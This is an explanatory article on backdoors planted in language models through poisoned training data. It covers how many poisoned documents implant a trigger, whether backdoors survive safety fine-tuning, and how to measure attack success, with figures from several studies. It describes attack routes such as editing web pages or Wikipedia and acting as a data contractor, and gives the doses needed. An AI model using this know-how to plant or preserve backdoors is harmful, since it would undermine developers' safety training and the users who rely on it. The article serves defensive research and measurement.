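# How many poisoned training examples leave a backdoor that survives safety fine-tuning

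## Backdoors, training stages and the two numbers in question

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. An outsider can create one by slipping their own text into the model's training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model answers normally until a prompt includes that feature, and only then produces gibberish or helps with a dangerous request.

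Developers train their models to behave well before releasing them, and this safety training may or may not remove a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier. Someone who finds planted text in a training corpus therefore needs to know whether there is enough of it to create a backdoor, and whether there is enough to create one that still works after safety training. The best-known measurements concern the first question, but it is easy to misquote them as answers to the second.

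### How developers train a language model

The first and longest phase is pretraining. The developer splits a huge body of text, most of it from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Most of the model's general ability comes from this phase, but the "base model" it produces continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Some developers add further stages after the main run. The report on a fully open model, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer documents.

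Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually by some combination of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts x with desired answers y. The optimiser reduces −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. This objective is close to that of pretraining. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. It trains the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the end of SFT.

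In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the use of such a program to train OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on mathematics.

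Post-training stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several open models. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, DPO and then RL, while Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to RL, with no SFT. A claim that a backdoor "survived post-training" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the post-training used.

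Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Developers use the same three methods to teach other things, such as arithmetic, so a stage counts as safety fine-tuning only if its data or reward teaches safety. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line assistant whose training included both safety and non-safety stages. The SFT data included preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference judgements, to teach safety, and the DPO stage used the safety preferences from the same set. The final RL stage rewarded the model for completing shell tasks correctly, so a backdoor that survives it has not survived any additional safety training.

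### A phrase that brings out German

Suppose somebody wants a model to answer in German whenever an English question contains the made-up phrase "marble otter lantern". They add texts to the training data in which the phrase is followed by German. Each of these texts is a poisoned example, a training document or prompt-response pair planted to teach a hidden behaviour. The phrase is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the behaviour, and answering in German is the target behaviour. The finished model has a backdoor if it answers in German when the phrase is present and in English when it is not. A model that switches to German at random, or that always answers in English despite being trained on poisoned examples, does not have a backdoor.

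Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted this behaviour, a switch from English to German, in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They chose it partly because software can check the language of an answer and the check depends little on the model's capability.

Another, less obvious reason was that an unprompted switch into German is abnormal at every stage of training, so an experimenter can look for it both before and after safety fine-tuning. A trigger for harmful answers can't be tested in a base model, because pretraining has already taught the model to continue harmful text with more harmful text. The trigger's effect becomes visible only after later training has taught the model to refuse.

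### Who could plant the data

Nearly anyone can plant text in pretraining data, since anybody can edit an encyclopedia article or publish a web page. Web-scale datasets hold billions of samples, too many for people to check by hand, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) pointed out. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimated how much of one open pretraining dataset an attacker could alter through Wikipedia alone. It multiplied Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the dataset by an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which gave about 0.27% of the whole dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined text planted in public web discussions.

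Publishing a page does not guarantee that a developer will train on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in the study by Souly and colleagues, considers attackers more limited by access to the training set than by the number of examples they can write. There were also no known real cases of such attacks to reason from in 2023, according to that year's work on web-scale datasets.

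Post-training data are harder for outsiders to tamper with. Zhang and colleagues describe proprietary alignment datasets as heavily curated and often manually verified, so they consider attacks on pretraining more practical. But curation is better at keeping out web users than people who supply the data. Developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could become one, though they add that the feasibility of this route is less well studied. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and treat the SFT examples and the preference data as separate targets, which different third parties might corrupt. RL that relies on a reward model can be attacked through the preference data used to train that model. If a program does the scoring instead, there are no preference judgements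 to corrupt, though someone still supplies the tasks and the program.

How much further training a backdoor must survive depends on when the poisoned examples enter the training process. A web author's text enters before safety fine-tuning begins, while a contractor's examples may enter halfway through it or at the end.

### Implanting and surviving

The implanting number is the smallest count of poisoned examples that makes the trigger work once the model has trained on them. The surviving number is the smallest count that leaves the trigger working after the safety fine-tuning that follows. Here is an invented case with the German phrase:

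- Before safety fine-tuning, a model that saw 300 poisoned examples answers 95 of 100 triggered prompts in German.
- After safety fine-tuning, the same model answers 2 of 100 triggered prompts in German.

The implanting number in this case is 300 or lower. For the surviving number, we know only that 300 was too few. It might be 400 or 40,000, or it might not exist, if this safety training would erase the behaviour however many examples had taught it. To find out, the experimenter would have to train again with more planted text and repeat the same safety fine-tuning each time, which is expensive when the planted text belongs in pretraining. The surviving number also depends on the safety training as much as on the poison. Doubling the safety data may change it, but won't change the implanting number, which is measured before safety training.

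*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* shows the same gap on a small scale. The planted text was meant to make models favour one entity over another. This bias has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but the comparison before and after SFT is still relevant. Before SFT, a 65-million-parameter model with 0.1% of its pretraining tokens poisoned preferred the promoted entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After SFT, the difference was 7.4 points. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the original effect remained after SFT.

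Souly and colleagues used 250 planted documents to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish. That number is the one most easily misread, because it covers only implanting the backdoor. Souly and colleagues state that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic safety post-training, and Anthropic's summary lists resistance to post-training as an additional challenge for the attacker. Second-hand accounts are less precise. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) open *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* by writing that poisoning can implant behaviours that survive safety post-training, "sometimes from relatively few poisoned examples", and cite the 250-document study among five works. Some of the cited works support the claim about survival and some support the claim about few examples, but a reader who combines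 the claims will conclude that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that survives safety post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not claim.

A low reading before safety training can also mislead, so a failed trigger test on a base model is weak evidence that nobody implanted a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor hardly showed at the end of pretraining and emerged only after clean SFT. The base model had already learned the backdoor but couldn't show it, because it hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor then persisted through DPO and RL in some of their settings.

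### Budgets in percentages

Early work on pretraining stated the amount of poison as a rate, the planted share of all training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same rate means more planted text. Under the common "compute-optimal" rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and a model of 13 billion gets 260 billion, so 0.1% is 12 million planted tokens for the first and 260 million for the second. At 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, that is roughly 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. If an attack needed a fixed percentage, the attacker's workload would grow with the model, and the largest models would be the safest. The early experiments could not test whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed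 amount, because Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, which made 0.1% always equal to 100 million tokens.

### Why clean training might leave a backdoor alone

A backdoor can survive thousands of examples of good behaviour. The usual explanation is that the training objectives don't measure how the model responds to a trigger that is missing from the training prompts. SFT reduces −log π(y | x) for the prompts x in its dataset. If no prompt contains "marble otter lantern", the loss doesn't depend on what the model does after that phrase. Two models that differ only in their answers to triggered prompts get the same loss, so training doesn't directly favour the clean one. DPO has the same gap, because it compares answers only to the prompts in its dataset. In RL, the scorer could mark down a German answer, but the model never gives one without the phrase.

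This hypothesis needs to be tested, and the argument for it is incomplete. The model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so an update meant for one behaviour can disturb another, even one under little direct pressure to change.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, came close to a direct test of the hypothesis. They planted eight backdoors in open models, including one that switches the output to German, and then continued training in different ways. A control run on clean web text without any triggers left the backdoors as strong as before. When 1% of the texts contained a trigger followed by the ordinary English continuation, 20 training steps were enough to suppress that backdoor, which at the paper's batch size means about 200 corrective texts among some 20,000. These results fit the hypothesis, but the control run was equally short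 and could have missed a slow decline. Souly and colleagues saw their German switch weaken slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. Bouger and colleagues also found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others whose triggers never appeared in the corrective data. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German switch also suppressed a French one, probably because the two share parameters.

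The evidence from safety fine-tuning fits the hypothesis less well. Sanderson and colleagues planted a trigger for harmful answers during SFT, then applied clean preference training with either DPO or reward-model RL. Both methods reduced the backdoor's effect to nearly zero. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reports a possible mechanism for backdoors of this kind. After a short trigger, the model's internal activity still mostly reflects the harmful request in the prompt, so training on safe answers to harmful requests overwrites the pathway that the backdoor uses, even though the safety data don't contain the trigger.

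That suggests a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a backdoor is most likely to last when the later data address neither its trigger nor its target behaviour. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this. Their gibberish backdoor persisted through SFT and DPO, while their backdoor for harmful answers did not measurably persist, although they suspect their models may have been too weak to learn the second. The German switch also fits, because the backdoor lost most of its effect when Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Those data targeted the language but not the phrase.

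## What to count and what to measure

A single reading from a single model can't show whether a backdoor lasts. A durability test has six steps:

1. Fix the trigger and the target behaviour, and decide what will count as a success before looking at any output.
2. Choose the unit in which to count the poison.
3. Train two models on the same data, one with the poisoned examples added and one without.
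4. Measure both models, with the trigger and without it.
5. Give both models the same clean safety training.
6. Repeat the measurements after every stage of that training, with the same prompts and the same sampling settings.

Hu and colleagues come close to this design. They measured their command-line assistant after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL, and put an unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages. Measuring after each stage shows which one weakened the backdoor. Suppose one backdoor falls from 90% to 5% during SFT and stays there, while another stays at 90% until RL lowers it to 5%. Both end at the same figure, but a developer who skips RL would remove only the first.

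### Documents, tokens, copies and steps

The two best-known counts for pretraining are based on documents of very different lengths. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The lowest dose in Hu and colleagues' main series of reduced doses was 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each.

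| | Souly and colleagues, 13B model | Hu and colleagues, 4B model, 0.0005% run |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
| Tokens per document | 1,680 | about 200 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| All training tokens | 260 billion | 100 billion |
| Poison rate, by tokens | 0.00016% | 0.0005% |

The second dose has ten times as many documents as the first but only about a fifth more tokens, and its rate is about three times as high. Someone who reads that one attack needed 250 documents and another used 2,500 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the second attacker planted far more text. Equal document counts can also hide a difference in the amount of text. Hu and colleagues also trained models with 250 documents, but at 200 tokens each those total about 50,000 tokens, less than an eighth of the total for 250 documents in the earlier experiments.

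Nobody has shown that tokens are the right unit either. A long document may mention the trigger once, followed by a thousand tokens of target behaviour, while five short documents with the same total length may mention it five times. A careful report gives the number of poisoned documents, their average length and the total training tokens, so readers can calculate the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the training data.

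Copies also make the count ambiguous. If the same text appears on ten web pages, the corpus contains one distinct document, but the model trains on it ten times. Repeated passes over the data have the same effect. Hu and colleagues made one pass over their pretraining corpus but five over their SFT data, so 100 poisoned examples in the SFT data would have given the model 500 exposures. Either number would be defensible if the experimenter said whether it counted examples or exposures.

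The last unit is the training step. At each step the optimiser takes a batch of texts and updates the parameters once, so several poisoned examples in one batch share a single update. In some experiments on Pythia, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in batches of 1,024 texts. About 500 poisoned examples took five steps when they made up 10% of each batch, but only one step at 50%. Batches with a higher share of poison needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same ASR. Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

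Poison scattered at random through a web-scale corpus rarely bunches like this. The 4B run took roughly 122,000 steps, so 2,500 randomly placed documents would fall in about 2,475 different steps. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, with documents of the same length, there would be about 500,000 documents, or four per step on average, and almost every step would contain some. That is 200 times as many documents but only about 48 times as many poisoned steps, so the choice between counting documents and counting steps matters mainly at high doses.

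### What counts as a success

Three percentages describe most backdoors. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for prompts with a similar but wrong trigger. For the German switch, the triggered prompts would contain "marble otter lantern", the trigger-free prompts would contain no odd phrase, and the near-trigger prompts would contain something like "marble heron lantern".

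ASR, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy need to be read together. A model with an ASR of 95% but near-trigger accuracy of 30% has learned to switch language after almost any strange phrase. One Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on poisoned data had an ASR of 96%, clean accuracy of 100% and near-trigger accuracy of 93%, so its backdoor was fairly specific. The three figures can also change separately. In one of the Pythia runs, near-trigger accuracy dipped after poisoning and recovered quickly under clean training, while ASR declined slowly. ASR alone would not have shown that the backdoor was becoming more precise as it weakened.

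Gibberish backdoors usually come with a different measure, perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with the trigger and without it, and took the difference in average perplexity. They treat a rise above 50 as a successful attack, because the text has visibly degraded by then.

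That threshold is a judgement by eye, and the measure is an average, so it doesn't convert into an ASR. If the trigger raised perplexity by 200 on 75 of the 300 prompts and had no effect on the other 225, the average rise would be 50. A rise of 200 and an ASR of 90% may both describe strong backdoors, but we can't measure how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning by comparing one measure before it with the other after it.

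Someone or something also has to decide whether each answer shows the target behaviour. Compliance with a harmful request is harder to judge than the language of an answer, and Souly and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, for that. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

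measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear different. Both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge's errors lower the measured rate to 46% for one model and raise it to 60% for the other.

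Their example compares two systems, but a durability test has the same problem because it compares a model with a later version of itself. Safety training changes how a model writes, so a judge that was accurate on the earlier style may be less accurate on the later one. Judge errors distort the result most when little of the backdoor remains. When α is zero, the formula reduces to the FPR, so a judge that wrongly flags 2% of normal answers will produce a 2% ASR for a backdoor that is gone.

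Hu and colleagues searched each answer for the planted command by text matching, then used a second model to check a sample of the matches. For their two main types of trigger, it rated 98.5% and 93.7% of the sampled matches as commands that would run. This is a good check on false positives, but it doesn't reveal working variants that the text matching missed, since the second model received only answers that had already matched.

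### One answer or thirty-two

A model samples its answers with some randomness, so the same triggered prompt may bring out German once and English the next time. Pass@1 ASR is the average success rate of single answers. Pass@k ASR counts a prompt as a success if at least one of k answers shows the target behaviour. (The name comes from tests of code-writing models, where a correct program "passes".)

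Suppose every answer has the same chance p of showing the behaviour, independently of the others. One answer fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a backdoor fires in each answer with probability p = 1%, the chance that it fires at least once in k = 32 independent answers is 27.5%. With p = 10%, that chance is 96.6%. A backdoor that fires in 1% of answers therefore looks modest when measured per answer but substantial when measured over 32 answers.

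*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that separate answers sampled for the same prompt are independent. The assumption of equal chances is harder to meet, because prompts differ. Suppose 1,000 triggered prompts have an average p of 4%. If each prompt has a 4% chance, Pass@32 is 73%. If 40 prompts always work and 960 never do, Pass@32 is only 4%, because extra attempts don't help on prompts that never work. Uneven chances can only lower Pass@k below the formula's value for the average p.

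One of the 4B runs by Hu and colleagues falls between these extremes. At a poison rate of 0.1%, its Pass@1 after the final stage was 3.96% and its Pass@32 was 20.0%, both calculated from the same 32 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce the planted command, Pass@32 would have been about 73%. The command appeared in roughly 1,270 of the 32,000 answers, all of them on 200 prompts, for an average of about six in 32 answers on each of those prompts. Neither percentage alone shows that the backdoor was fairly strong on some prompts and never appeared on most.

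*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same unevenness in attempts to get frontier models to answer harmful requests. On any one prompt, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over prompts, that chance fell much more slowly for most models, because a small share of prompts had extremely low chances of success. Putting an average Pass@1 into the formula therefore won't give the correct average Pass@1000.

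In practice the experimenter draws n answers per prompt, counts the c successes among them, and estimates Pass@k for that prompt as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n would all be failures. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k answers, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends between 2k and 4k to keep the noise down. With n = k = 32, as in the command-line experiments, each prompt simply scores 1 if any answer hit and 0 if none did. That is a crude reading of a single prompt, though averaging over 1,000 of them removes much of the noise.

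Pass@1 should never be compared with Pass@32. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published case of this mistake in research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what it should refuse. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 answers per prompt, while its rival scored 31% using a single answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. In a durability test, the same mistake could create a false trend. If one paper reported the Pass@1 of the 4B run above (3.96%) and another its Pass@32 (20.0%), a reader might think the backdoor had grown fivefold, when both numbers describe the same answers from the same model.

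Comparing Pass@k figures requires the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, as well as the same k. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, the single-answer success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

Which figure matters more depends on the threat. Hu and colleagues favour Pass@32 because a deployed assistant meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a command that needs to run only once to do its damage. It is less convincing where each failure might alert the user, or where the attacker gets one chance. Pass@1 is closer to the attacker's chance of success in a single encounter. Both figures come from the same answers, so there is little reason to report only one.

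### Persistence as a ratio

The simplest measure of persistence is a ratio:

persistence = ASR after later training ÷ ASR before it.

In the invented German case, where 95 of 100 triggered prompts worked before safety fine-tuning and 2 of 100 after it, persistence is 2 ÷ 95, or about 2%. This ratio is informative when the success rate before fine-tuning is high, but it can be absurd when that rate is low, as three single runs of the 4B model by Hu and colleagues show. The percentages for those runs are Pass@32.

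| Poison rate | After SFT | After DPO and RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 0.89 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.0005% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.33 |

With the smallest dose, the number of prompts that worked went from 6 out of 1,000 to 3 after DPO, and then to 14. By the ratio alone, this was the most durable backdoor of the three, but the counts are small and the changes are probably mostly noise. Only the run that kept 89% of its effect had much of an effect to begin with.

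A low starting value can also mean that the model has learned the behaviour but can't yet show it. In the 1.7B models with an ordinary file path as the trigger, average Pass@32 was 2.9% at the end of pretraining, 55.9% after SFT and 51.9% after RL. Dividing the last figure by the first gives a persistence of almost 1,800%. The rate jumped when SFT taught the models the conversation format, so 2.9% isn't a fair baseline. For a backdoor that produces harmful answers, a base model has no meaningful baseline.

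Starting from the first stage at which the behaviour is visible gives a more sensible number, here 51.9 ÷ 55.9, or 93%. But the SFT data in those experiments included safety examples, so the ratio leaves out any of the behaviour that those examples had already removed. It would be cleaner to teach the format first with data unrelated to the target behaviour, then measure the behaviour, and only then start the safety training. Souly and colleagues did something close to this with Pythia. In one version of the test, they trained the poisoned model on general instructions before giving it the German questions with English answers.

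A backdoor's persistence also depends on the amount of later training. Souly and colleagues implanted the German switch in several ways, each time until ASR was near 100%, and then continued training on clean text. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a test that ended early would have ranked them in the opposite order. Absolute ASR before and after the later training, reported with the amount of that training, is harder to misread than any ratio.

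### Controls and repeated runs

Testing the unpoisoned model with the trigger shows whether the trigger does anything without the poison, since an odd string of symbols might push any model into another language. It also reveals the judge's false positives, because an unpoisoned model has no backdoor to find. Testing the poisoned model without the trigger shows whether it produces the target behaviour anyway.

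Hu and colleagues ran both controls. The unpoisoned models never produced the planted command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it without the trigger in at most 0.06% of answers, which amounted to as many as 1.0% of prompts under Pass@32. The 1.4% result at a poison rate of 0.0005% is only slightly above that background rate, but it is more credible than the small gap suggests because the same run scored 0% on the same tasks without the trigger. A control has to use the same model, prompts and k as the result it supports.

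Even with good controls, a single poisoned model is only one sample, because training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values, which are set by a number called the seed. The 51.9% for the 1.7B model is an average over three seeds, whose results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. More test prompts would not narrow that range, because with 1,000 prompts and a true rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is already only about 3 percentage points either way. Nearly all of the 59-point spread comes from differences between the trained models.

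Papers often show the lowest and highest of three runs as a shaded band. If the runs differ only by chance, a fourth has a 50% chance of landing outside the band, because each of the four is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. Even bands this rough take a lot of computing. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, three seeds for each of 24 pretraining set-ups. Their fine-tuning experiments take less computing, and for those they highlight the median of five runs, which can be high even if two of the runs fail.

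Results from single runs need even more caution. Hu and colleagues compare their lower doses with a 20.0% result that was the best of three seeds at that rate; the worst scored 3.8%. Part of the apparent fall from 20.0% to 0.8% at a tenth of the dose could therefore be chance, though 0.8% is still below the worst seed. They attribute the rise from 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% to 1.4% at 0.0005% to seed noise, which seems right.

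### What a zero shows

If the trigger fails in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, or roughly 3 ÷ n for n trials that all fail. A backdoor that fires once in 500 answers would probably have been detected in this test, but one that fires once in 5,000 would probably have been missed.

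The trials have to be independent for this to hold. A thousand answers to one prompt bound the hit rate for that prompt only. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 32 answers to each of 1,000 prompts don't count as 32,000 independent trials. It is safer to count prompts. If none of 1,000 prompts gives a hit in 32 answers, then at 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of prompts of that kind would give a hit in 32 answers.

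The bound also applies only to the model tested, not to other models trained on the same data. If an experimenter trains three models with a given dose and none acquires the backdoor, the same arithmetic shows that the success rate across training runs could still be as high as 63%. Three runs are therefore weak evidence that a dose is too small to work, even if the test prompts firmly rule out a backdoor in each model.

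All of this assumes that the test prompts contain the trigger. Prompts without it measure only clean accuracy, however many are used, and normal clean accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

Guessing is close to hopeless when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. Three words from a vocabulary of 20,000 can form 8 trillion phrases, so a million guesses would have about a 1 in 8 million chance of including the right one. Near misses help only if the backdoor is imprecise. If near-trigger accuracy is close to 100%, the model answers "marble heron lantern" in English, as it would any prompt without the trigger, and the tester can't tell that two of the three words were correct.

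## How many examples implant a backdoor during pretraining

Most of the evidence on how many examples implant a backdoor during pretraining comes from one set of runs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They used a gibberish backdoor, which they could measure in a base model without fine-tuning it. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

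### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, and they used three random seeds for each number of poisoned documents.

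The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but worked at every size with 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 counted as success. The table gives approximate readings from Anthropic's published charts of the 250-document runs on compute-optimal data.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate, by tokens | Training completed when perplexity starts to rise | Poisoned documents seen by then | Perplexity rise late in training |
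|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

At any given percentage of training, all four models had processed about the same number of poisoned documents, but the 13B model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model. The 13B model's perplexity began to rise after about 150 poisoned documents. If the 600M model needed 190, a requirement proportional to the amount of data would have been about 4,100 for the 13B model, and one proportional to the square root of the data would have been almost 900.

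In the 500-document runs, perplexity also began to climb after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, 20–25% of the way through training. In the three larger models it ended no higher than with 250 documents, so doubling the number made the backdoor appear earlier but did not make it stronger. The failure at 100 documents is less surprising given this timing, because those runs ended at about the point where perplexity began to climb in the others. Nobody tested a number between 100 and 250, so the minimum needed to implant this backdoor could be well below 250.

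The paper's title calls the required number of poison samples "near-constant", which is fair but loose. At 250 documents, the 600M model learned last and ended with roughly half the effect of the others, so that dose may have been barely enough for it. At 500, the differences between model sizes mostly disappeared. The three doses are far enough apart to rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the data, but they could not easily distinguish a constant requirement from one that rises or falls slowly with scale.

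The comparison between sizes is also weak because model size and the amount of clean text rise together. Runs on half and double the usual data separate the two. The 600M model was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and each time perplexity jumped after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents. For the 2B model, trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens, the jump came after roughly 100 to 200. Quadrupling the clean text at a fixed model size made no obvious difference to the number of poisoned documents seen before the jump.

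### A switch to German in Pythia

A model can produce gibberish just by no longer writing sensibly, so the result might not apply to more specific behaviours. Souly and colleagues also tested the German switch in Pythia 6.9B. To save compute, they resumed the model's original pretraining from a checkpoint after 71,000 of 143,000 batches and continued for 100 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures).

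The experiments varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Across a wider comparison, the overall poison rate ran from 0.1% to 5%. (These nine mixtures alone would give rates from 2% to 50%, so the lowest rates must come from sparser mixtures.) At a rate of 0.1%, a model must train on 50 times as much text as at 5% to get the same number of poisoned examples. Even so, the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far.

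The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect on how many poisoned examples it took to implant the backdoor. At a given density of poisoned examples within a batch, the number was about the same whether poisoned batches were consecutive or separated by four clean batches. Only density changed the number, and denser batches required more poisoned examples.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues kept the poison fixed and varied how much clean text came before it. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text, using the same learning rate (which controls the size of each update). All three reached a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

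They also fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

The formula matches the measured results only if β counts fully poisoned batches, although the paper describes it as the number of poisoned samples. It then gives an ASR of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The formula doesn't include the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different equation, so the formula is best treated as a summary of these runs.

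### What has to be repeated

Four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 examples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. This isn't a clean comparison because the behaviours and starting models differ. Still, both this result and the density experiment fit Souly and colleagues' tentative suggestion that the number of separate updates on poisoned text matters more than the number of examples.

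These steps don't have to be consecutive, although the paper calls them "sequential gradient steps". The frequency experiment shows this for gaps of a few steps, and the gibberish runs show it for much longer gaps. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, the 13B model trained on about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next, and the effect still accumulated.

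The number of updates can't be the only factor either. Denser batches reached a given ASR in slightly fewer steps, so the extra examples in each batch had some effect, though much less than they would have had in separate batches. Souly and colleagues leave the hypothesis for further investigation. They add that the density effect appears only when a batch holds many poisoned examples, and they don't expect such batches in realistic attacks.

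If the hypothesis is right, "the model saw the poison 250 times" is ambiguous. It could mean 250 different documents spread throughout training, one document copied 250 times, or 250 examples in a single batch. The pretraining experiments support a count only for different documents at random positions. Each of those documents had its own text, but all of them linked the trigger to gibberish. The experiments don't show whether 250 copies of one page would have worked as well, because a model might memorise the page without learning a rule that carries over to new prompts.

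### Why clean text dilutes the poison so little

Souly and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples. Each poisoned document is a smaller share of a bigger corpus, but the bigger model learns more from it, so the two effects might cancel. The slow learning of the 600M model fits this explanation. The runs on half and double the data fit it less well, because they showed no visible dilution even with model size fixed. If more clean text barely weakens the poison, greater learning efficiency has little to offset. But these runs covered only the two smaller sizes and a fourfold range of data, so they could have missed a weak dilution effect.

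A better explanation is that clean text, in any amount, contains no evidence against what a rare trigger teaches the model, just as safety data without the trigger may not remove a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea for very simple models.

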